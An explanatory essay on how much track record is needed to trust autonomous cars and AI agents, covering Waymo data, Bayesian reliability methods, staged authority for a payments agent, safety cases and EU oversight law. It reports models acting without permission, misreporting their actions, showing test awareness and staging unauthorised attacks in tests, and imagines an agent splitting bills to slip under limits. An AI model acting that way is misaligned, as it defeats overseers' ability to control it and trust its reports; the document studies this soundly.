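The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

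That is the easiest case. Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and their makers want to show that they are safer than people, not merely no worse. If H is the human rate and λ is the cars' true rate, the distance needed is:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so halving that gap makes the required distance roughly four times as long.

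| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Showing a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same percentage reduction in injuries would take far fewer miles.

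Kalra and Paddock consider even these distances optimistic, because the formula treats the human rate as known and fixed. Many injuries are missing from the official statistics. The human death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so cars that are safer than one decade's drivers may not be safer than the next decade's.

In December 2025, Derek Jones called the calculation silly on an engineers' mailing list because nobody is limited to 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driving an hour a day, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same thread, Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place. Jones's fleet would establish how safe the cars had been, but only after somebody had decided to allow mass use and passengers and pedestrians had served as test subjects.

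### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now has a fleet large enough to test some of this. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The numbers of crashes below follow from its percentages:

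| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. There were only three serious crashes, but human drivers would have been expected to have 58. If that estimate is right, the reduction is very likely between 85 and 99 per cent.

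Waymo's researchers have published their method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals, including a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 per cent. The newer figures use the same method on nearly five times the distance, but peer reviewers haven't necessarily checked each update.

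The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. Companies must report even slight contact to the federal government, which ordinary drivers would never do. The researchers therefore read 736 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. On that basis, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

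The study found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that results for all reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin. The IIHS could make the comparison only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies don't have to disclose.

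### Whether anyone can compare deaths yet

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injuries or worse, and its cars have driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 5 per cent chance of having none. So even a record with no deaths would barely meet the usual standard of proof, and a record with one death would not meet it until the cars had driven more miles.

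This could change fairly soon if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If their true death rate is a fifth of the human one, about 580 million miles would give a better than four-in-five chance of showing that they are less deadly. Waymo has lately been adding about 50 million miles a quarter, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in roughly a year and a half. But the national death rate includes motorways and country roads, so a fair comparison needs a local figure, which could lengthen or shorten the wait.

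In the meantime, the large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, because most of what prevents a serious crash also prevents a fatal one. But this inference could fail if the cars had a fault, such as misreading a particular kind of junction at speed, that seldom caused a crash but usually killed someone when it did.

### Criticism of the human benchmark

Waymo calls its data "unequivocal". Critics reply that the average human driver is easy to beat, because the average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars without modern safety equipment. They argue in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that beating this average may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that the average is the right comparison for measuring how its cars change the current level of danger on the roads. It also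 says that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Both sides have a point, because the right comparison depends on who is deciding. A city deciding whether to admit the cars should compare them with its existing traffic, while a sober passenger with a new car should compare the taxi with her own driving. If drivers like her have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs.

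Another adjustment that favours Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that police are thought to miss. Without it, the reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent, so the adjustment accounts for some of the reduction but not most of it.

The choice of place matters more. Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The estimated rates for human drivers on the same streets are 6.71 and 1.95, so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. The difference comes mainly from how people drive in each city. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snow and aren't adjusted for the time of day. The evidence on injuries is strong for those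 conditions, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be in heavy snow.

### Starting from ignorance

The rule of three uses only the test results, but people usually know something about a machine before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the results. It starts from a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test, and updates those probabilities as the results come in.

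Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what happens when the tester knows nothing beforehand. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Likewise, the agent that has taken 80 irreversible actions without a fault has about an even chance of taking the next 80 without one.

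A common requirement for airliners at the time allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. By the formula, a tester with no prior knowledge would have to run the software without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for an even chance that it would last another billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that tests alone can't establish reliability that high. Better statistics wouldn't help, because the test doesn't provide enough information.

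### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini and others later looked for a way to give credit for prior knowledge without exaggerating it. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. If she picks a curve because it is mathematically convenient, she adds assumptions she can't defend, and these may determine the result when a test has produced few or no failures. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what she can justify, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with those statements.

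Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to RAND's problem. The assessor has to believe two things beforehand:

- With probability θ, the car's death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal, ε.
- The rate can't be below some floor, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

In their example, the goal is for the car to have a hundredth of the human death rate. After n miles without a death, the assessor wants to claim that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p.

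Infinitely many priors fit her two beliefs, and the method uses the one that leaves her least confident in the claim. For a record without deaths, this worst-case prior allows only two failure rates. It puts all of θ on ε itself, because of all the cars that meet the goal, one that barely meets it is the least likely to have a clean record. It puts the remaining probability just above p, because a car that barely fails the claim is the hardest to tell from a good one, while a much worse car would probably have killed someone during the test.

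Her confidence in the claim is then:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to the confidence she wants, c, and solving for the distance gives, to a close approximation:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The distances below are for 95 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Belief beforehand that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles without a death |
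|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who thinks the car is equally likely to meet or miss the goal needs almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles. Strong prior evidence cuts the required distance by three quarters. However, the belief in the 90 per cent row is bold, because it concerns a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the last row, the assessor is already as confident as she wants to be, so she doesn't need the test.

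With this method, the assessor also can't claim a rate better than the goal, however far the car drives without failing. Her prior beliefs don't distinguish a car that just meets the goal from one that beats it.

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. Even with 90 per cent belief that the car meets the goal, supporting a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles would take 3.88 billion miles if one person had died. After a death, the worst case is that any car that meets the goal would be practically perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death becomes strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the goal.

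The same calculation works for the agent. Suppose its owner is 90 per cent sure beforehand that it gets no more than one irreversible action in 10,000 wrong. He then needs only 76 faultless irreversible actions to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, so the 80 on record are enough. If he is only 10 per cent sure beforehand, he needs 517. Whether the record is long enough therefore depends on whether he has good grounds for his initial belief.

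### Where prior confidence can come from

Zhao and colleagues put most of their hope in simple safety systems that work separately from the machine-learning software, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a small program much more thoroughly than they can a neural network. In a longer version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest starting from the proportion of systems verified in the same way that turned out, after long use, to be free of dangerous faults. For the agent, a payment program that refuses any transfer above £500 is a better basis for confidence than the supplier's description of how carefully it trained the model.

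Littlewood and Strigini had already examined such sources of confidence and found each weaker for software than for other kinds of engineering. An engineer who loads a bridge well beyond normal traffic can reasonably infer that it will carry lighter loads. Software has no equivalent test, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs, and handling a difficult combination doesn't guarantee that it will handle an easy one.

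A good development process is only modest evidence that a system will succeed. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that probability is six in seven, so the chance of failure is still about 14 per cent. Combining a good process with a long test is better than relying on either alone, but the gain has been found to fall far short of what the most critical systems need.

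Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the 1993 paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not a fixed number, as some readers had thought. For instance, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt about such a test is whether the simulation was accurate, rather than whether it ran long enough.

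### How researchers measure AI agents

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do sets a much lower standard. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes four times in five. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

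A model's 80 per cent horizon can be far shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

Both figures describe how difficult a task an agent can manage at a fixed success rate, and both success rates are far too low for an irreversible decision. Nobody would let a clerk close accounts if one closure in five went wrong. Using the horizon to estimate an agent's reliability at shorter tasks may overstate it. Suppose an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours is equally likely to fail at any moment of a task. It would then complete 99 per cent of 14-minute tasks, but a success rate of 99.9 per cent would require tasks of about 83 seconds. Opus 4.5's results suggest that even these task lengths are too long. On the same assumption, its 80 per cent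 horizon would have been about 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found.

METR also could not easily measure the higher success rates directly. By the rule of three, an agent that completed 300 tasks without a failure would show only that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and long tasks are expensive to design and run.

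Like some other tests, the horizon scores only whether an agent finishes the task, so an agent that fixes a program but deletes the customer's backups on the way may count as succeeding. An agent's horizon can therefore double without any change in how often it does permanent damage. Longer horizons may even raise the total damage, because people give more capable agents longer jobs with more irreversible steps.

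### People get licences on short records too

It may seem unfair to require 275 million miles without a death from a machine when a learner driver only has to pass a test that takes less than an hour. If she drove 1,000 miles without a death, the rule of three would show only that she kills fewer than three people per 1,000 miles, an upper bound about 275,000 times the average rate for human drivers.

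But the learner's miles are only a small part of the evidence about her. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and almost all of those drivers once passed a similar test. She has eyes and reflexes much like theirs, has spent years crossing roads, and doesn't want to die. In Bayesian terms, the record of millions of earlier drivers is the prior, so the examiner only has to check that she isn't unusually bad.

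Littlewood and Strigini say this kind of argument requires enough earlier cases to reveal the group's failure rate, and a new case that really belongs to the group. People meet both conditions fairly well. For software, they found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. Strigini notes that even in aviation, which has long experience of similar products, a regulator who can see that most airliner types have been safe must still judge whether a new type is one of the rare ones that kill passengers before anyone corrects the design.

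Human drivers and self-driving cars also differ in liability. A driver who causes a death can lose her licence or go to prison, which gives her a reason to take care but doesn't make her skilful. A company can also have to pay damages or lose its permit. The threat of a lawsuit affects how the company designs and tests the car, but it can't make the car slow down at a particular junction. A mistaken approval also affects every car that runs the software, not just one driver.

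The objection does show that nobody has to judge each machine on its own record alone. If 100 customers of the same supplier each had 80 faultless irreversible actions from the same version of an agent, doing similar work, their combined 8,000 would lower the bound from 3.7 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. No customer can do this calculation alone, because usually only the supplier can collect the records. The supplier would also have to know about the errors, which customers don't always notice or report.

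## When a track record stops applying

The limits on pooling many customers' records also apply to one customer's record over time. An owner who predicts next year's errors from last year's assumes that the chance of an error stays constant and that errors occur independently. Zhao and colleagues note that calculations like RAND's suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. An owner can carry a record forward only under these conditions:

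- The system is the same, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions.
- The new decisions are of the kinds that make up the record, with similar stakes.
- The surroundings are the same, including the people who supply the machine's inputs and those who supervise it.
- The recorded decisions were separate trials, so that a single hidden fault could not have spared or spoiled them all.

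### An update: GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it cited a new test of whether a model would exceed its permission when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

A model's safety record may not carry over to its next version. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on without asking permission or gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.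 Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps working past obstacles may also proceed without permission. A customer who counted only finished tasks could therefore have seen an improvement while a rarer, more serious error became more frequent.

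The press reports include no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. It may have been small, since Jain also said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But the admission is credible because the company was disclosing a fault in its own product the day before its annual developer conference.

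OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as people intend. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI also found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and models may behave differently when they detect a test.

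Inaccurate reports make a track record unreliable. An owner who counts successes from an agent's own summaries will miss any failures the agent leaves out, so the count should come from bank statements, logs or other records that the agent can't edit.

Owners can also miss an update, because a supplier may change the model without changing the product name. They need a fixed version, or at least notice of changes. New instructions, tools and permissions count as updates too. A year of clean edits is little evidence that an agent can be trusted with a new password that lets it delete databases.

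Part of a track record may still apply after an update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's overall safety might stay roughly constant while its machine-learning software changes, if a simple, separate safety system is mainly responsible for preventing crashes. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software makes different mistakes, which the safety system may handle less well.

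They also used 51 months of Waymo's road tests to try to forecast the effect of software updates. Their models let the rate of disengagements (occasions when control passes to the human driver) change as the software develops. They compared each model's past forecasts with what happened next and corrected later forecasts accordingly. This works for frequent events, but deaths and deleted databases are too rare to show a trend, and a run of good updates doesn't rule out a bad one.

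### From easy decisions to consequential ones

A track record can also lose its value when the software stays the same but people trust it with more serious work. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the software run with full auto-approval, without manual checks, in about 20 per cent of sessions. That share rose gradually with experience, to over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

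Anthropic sees this as a steady build-up of trust, though its default settings may explain part of the rise. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for programming, where they can undo many mistakes. In Anthropic's separate sample of actions by customers' own agents, the vast majority were low-risk. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, installing fixes on live websites 3.6 and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4. Someone who has watched an agent edit test files for 700 sessions has learned little about whether it should change a live website, but full auto-approval lets it do both.

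Anthropic concludes more optimistically that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good evidence that the agent finishes more work with less help, but not that it does less harm, since people also intervene less when they pay less attention.

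The earlier record also partly reflects the user's judgment. When she had to approve each command, she may have blocked errors that the agent will now make unchecked. Anyone using that record to justify auto-approval should count every bad proposal she blocked as an error by the agent.

### When the surroundings change

Even a small share of unfamiliar cases can outweigh a long record. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 payments without an error, so the rule of three puts its error rate below 0.3 per cent. Next month, 2 per cent of the invoices will come from a country whose invoices it has never handled. It could get all of those wrong, so the upper bound for the month is:

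(0.98 × 0.3%) + (0.02 × 100%) ≈ 2.3%

Nearly all of this comes from the unfamiliar invoices, and another 10,000 payments of the old kind would barely reduce it. The owner should send those invoices to a person, which requires a way to recognise them.

People may also change their behaviour because of the machine. Once fraudsters learn that an agent pays invoices under £500 without asking for approval, they will send invoices for £490. A record with honest suppliers doesn't show how the agent would respond to these. The agent's success can also attract fraud, because a trick that works on a widely used agent is worth more.

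The people supervising a machine can change as well. Zhao and colleagues warn that as driving software improves, test drivers are likely to become less able to take over when they should, because they trust the car more and watch the road less closely. The number of disengagements, or switches from software to human control, can then fall partly because drivers miss dangers. They call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements as a measure of safety, since companies would have a reason to reduce the number without improving the car.

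### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent for 100 days, each copy makes one decision a day, and none of the 10,000 decisions is an error. If the copies fail independently, an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of error per decision would have only a 0.999^10,000 chance of such a clean record, or about one in 22,000. The record would then be strong evidence that the agent's error rate is lower than one in 1,000.

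But the copies share a model, so a single event, such as a change in the format of a bank's files, might make them all fail on the same day. If they always fail together, the chance of a clean record is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The company then has only 100 separate trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

Whether the copies fail independently or together, they average one error every ten days. Independent copies make errors one at a time, so staff can notice the problem and fix it. Copies that always fail together go an average of 1,000 days without an error, which gives them a cleaner record, and then make 100 errors at once.

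Real copies fall between these extremes, because they share a model but see different cases. Even separately written programs don't fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, written by different people to the same specification, on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Copies of one model have far more in common, so an owner judging their track record should count the separate days, suppliers and kinds of case it covers, as well as the number of decisions. For the same reason, a second copy that checks the first one's work may approve its mistakes.

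### Authority in stages

An owner who lacks a usable track record for an agent can limit what it may do until there is evidence for allowing more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. An owner who grants authority in stages decides in advance what evidence will justify extending it and what events will lead to reducing it.

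Take an invented firm whose agent pays suppliers. The firm will accept an average loss from errors of up to a per payment. If a wrong payment costs at most M, and staff recover a share r of that money in time, the rule of three gives the number of clean payments it needs:

n = 3 × M × (1 − r) / a

If a is £1 and no money is recovered, a limit of £500 requires 1,500 clean payments and a limit of £5,000 requires 15,000. If the firm holds larger payments for 24 hours and staff recover 80 per cent of the money at risk in that time, the £5,000 limit requires only 3,000.

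| Stage | What the agent may do | Clean decisions needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose payments in a silent run, while staff pay as before | None |
| 2 | Make each payment after a person approves it | 300 silent proposals |
| 3 | Pay up to £500 alone, to suppliers whose bank details staff have checked | 1,500 payments of up to £500 |
| 4 | Pay those suppliers up to £5,000 alone; payments above £500 wait 24 hours | 3,000 payments between £500 and £5,000 |

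A person approves every payment that is larger than usual, goes to a new supplier or uses changed bank details, however good the record is. Fraudsters choose when to send such requests, so past honest requests are poor evidence that the next one is honest. A separate program caps each day's total, because the formula limits the average loss but not the damage from many errors at once.

Small payments don't count towards stage 4. The agent builds its record for that stage during stages 2 and 3, while a person still approves every payment above £500. A payment counts as clean only after someone has checked it against the order and the delivery, and 60 days have passed without a complaint. Wrong proposals count as errors even if the person blocks them. If the firm makes 80 small payments and 15 larger ones each working day, 1,500 small payments take 19 working days plus the 60-day wait. The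 3,000 larger payments take 200 working days, or nearly ten months. Without the 24-hour hold, the firm would need 1,000 working days, or about four years.

One error among the small payments raises the number required from 1,500 to about 2,370. Restarting the count from zero would be more lenient over time, because an agent that gets one payment in 500 wrong, which is barely too many, will eventually make 1,500 clean payments in a row by luck. On average this takes about 9,600 payments, or six months, and the firm would then promote it.

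Demotion has to be faster than promotion. A single payment outside its authority returns the agent to stage 2, and so do two ordinary errors in a block of 500. An agent that errs once in 5,000 payments would trigger the second rule in about one block in 200, and one that errs once in 100 would trigger it in 96 per cent of blocks.

What an update resets depends on what has changed:

- *A new version of the model* returns the agent to stage 2 and sets every count to zero. The firm can test it on stored invoices with known answers, which supply most of the new count quickly if nobody has used them to adjust the agent. The last 300 decisions at each level must be new payments that a person approves.
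- *New instructions or tools* do the same for every kind of payment they could affect.
- *A new currency or type of supplier* sends only those payments back for approval.
- *A change to the program that enforces the limits* suspends all unapproved payments until engineers have checked it, but leaves the agent's counts alone.

The scheme can fail if managers promote the agent to meet a deadline, or if the agent splits a £900 bill into two payments under the limit. Demoting the agent also requires people to take over from it. If the firm has moved its clerks to other work, nobody can approve 80 payments a day, and managers will be tempted to overlook the second error.

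### Retesting after each change

If every update cancels the track record, owners may put off useful updates, including repairs to known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem in medical software through *predetermined change control plans*, and it issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need a new application.

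For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90 per cent of strokes on scans from the new scanner and to do no worse than the old version on scans from the old scanners. To test this, the maker would need scans with confirmed diagnoses, from the kinds of patient the program will be used on, that its developers have not used for training.

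Such a test becomes less reliable when developers repeat it on many versions. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 per cent. Testing the final version on new cases reduces this risk.

Retesting also misses failures that the tests don't cover. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra appeared much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authority. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the older model to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers. Both results can be right because the tasks differed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

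The stroke program has one stated use, so its maker can list most of the ways a change might matter. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model, but a firm that uses one only to pay suppliers can plan for how changes to the model might affect that job. The firm should keep the old version running until the new one has passed its tests.

### Safety cases

Someone still has to explain why a set of tests is enough for a particular use. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, covering autonomous systems that include machine learning. Their cases break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support or refute each directly. A "side claim" justifies each step, for example by explaining why the narrower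 claims together establish the broad one.

For the payments agent, the main claim might be that this version will lose less than £1 per payment on bills of up to £500 from known suppliers. Narrower claims would be that it seldom pays the wrong amount, that it can't exceed its limit, and that staff would notice if its performance changed. The evidence would include the 1,500 payments, an engineer's check of the program that enforces the limit, and a drill in which someone plants false invoices.

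Bloomfield and colleagues also have assessors write down "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a duplicate payment during testing. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. For instance, all 1,500 payments may have come from a quiet month without new suppliers. The firm then has to find evidence that answers the doubt, narrow the claim or accept less confidence in it. Assessors can look for defeaters by building a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

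Their template for updates requires separate support for the claims that the agreed change is adequate, that engineers have made and installed it correctly, and that the tools and procedures for making changes are sound. The firm can then see which parts of the case to redo. A new model undermines the evidence from the 1,500 payments, but the check of the limiting program still holds unless the new model can get round the limit in a way the old one couldn't.

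A safety case still requires judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for combining doubts into an overall level of confidence are a research topic, and that in many situations assessors will have to judge whether the remaining doubts are significant. Those assessors often work for the organisation that wants approval.

A long record can also make people careless about the argument that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that those responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But engineers had modified the aircraft during that time,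 including its equipment for refuelling in the air. Fuel that escaped during refuelling probably started the fire.

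## Rules and safeguards for decisions that are hard to reverse

A firm that writes a safety case for its payments agent usually decides whether the case is good enough. For some decisions, laws and official policies also specify what role a person must have. Most of these rules apply because the possible harm is severe or the decision changes someone's legal position, and few apply because the decision is irreversible. Officials may find severe harm and legal changes easier to recognise in advance.

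### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that the Act defines mainly by what people use the system for. It includes certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing such a system must be able to:

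- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, may be enough. The overseer must have the power to reverse an output, but the article doesn't oblige the supplier to make the output's effects reversible.

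Reversibility does matter elsewhere in the Act. Under Article 7, when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This test affects which systems the rules cover, but not how the overseer should treat a particular decision.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule exists because of the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match, according to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

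The second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses (amended text in ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*) and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety legislation (summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

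Regulators will also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. The testers had a working button for refusing each dangerous command in Claude Code, so their set-up would have passed a checklist, yet they stopped only 13.6 per cent of those commands.

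Chiodo and colleagues object that Article 14 takes too simple a view of human review. They cite earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight: the person understands the system, has the power to intervene, has the self-control to act on her own judgement, and shares the goals of the oversight. Article 14 mainly addresses the first two, but a clerk who understands a program and can stop it may still be afraid to do so.

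### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and insist that a human intervene.

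The right to human intervention doesn't depend on whether the decision is reversible, and the person affected will usually exercise it after the decision. If a program rejects her application for a flat, a reviewer might overturn the rejection a week later, after the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

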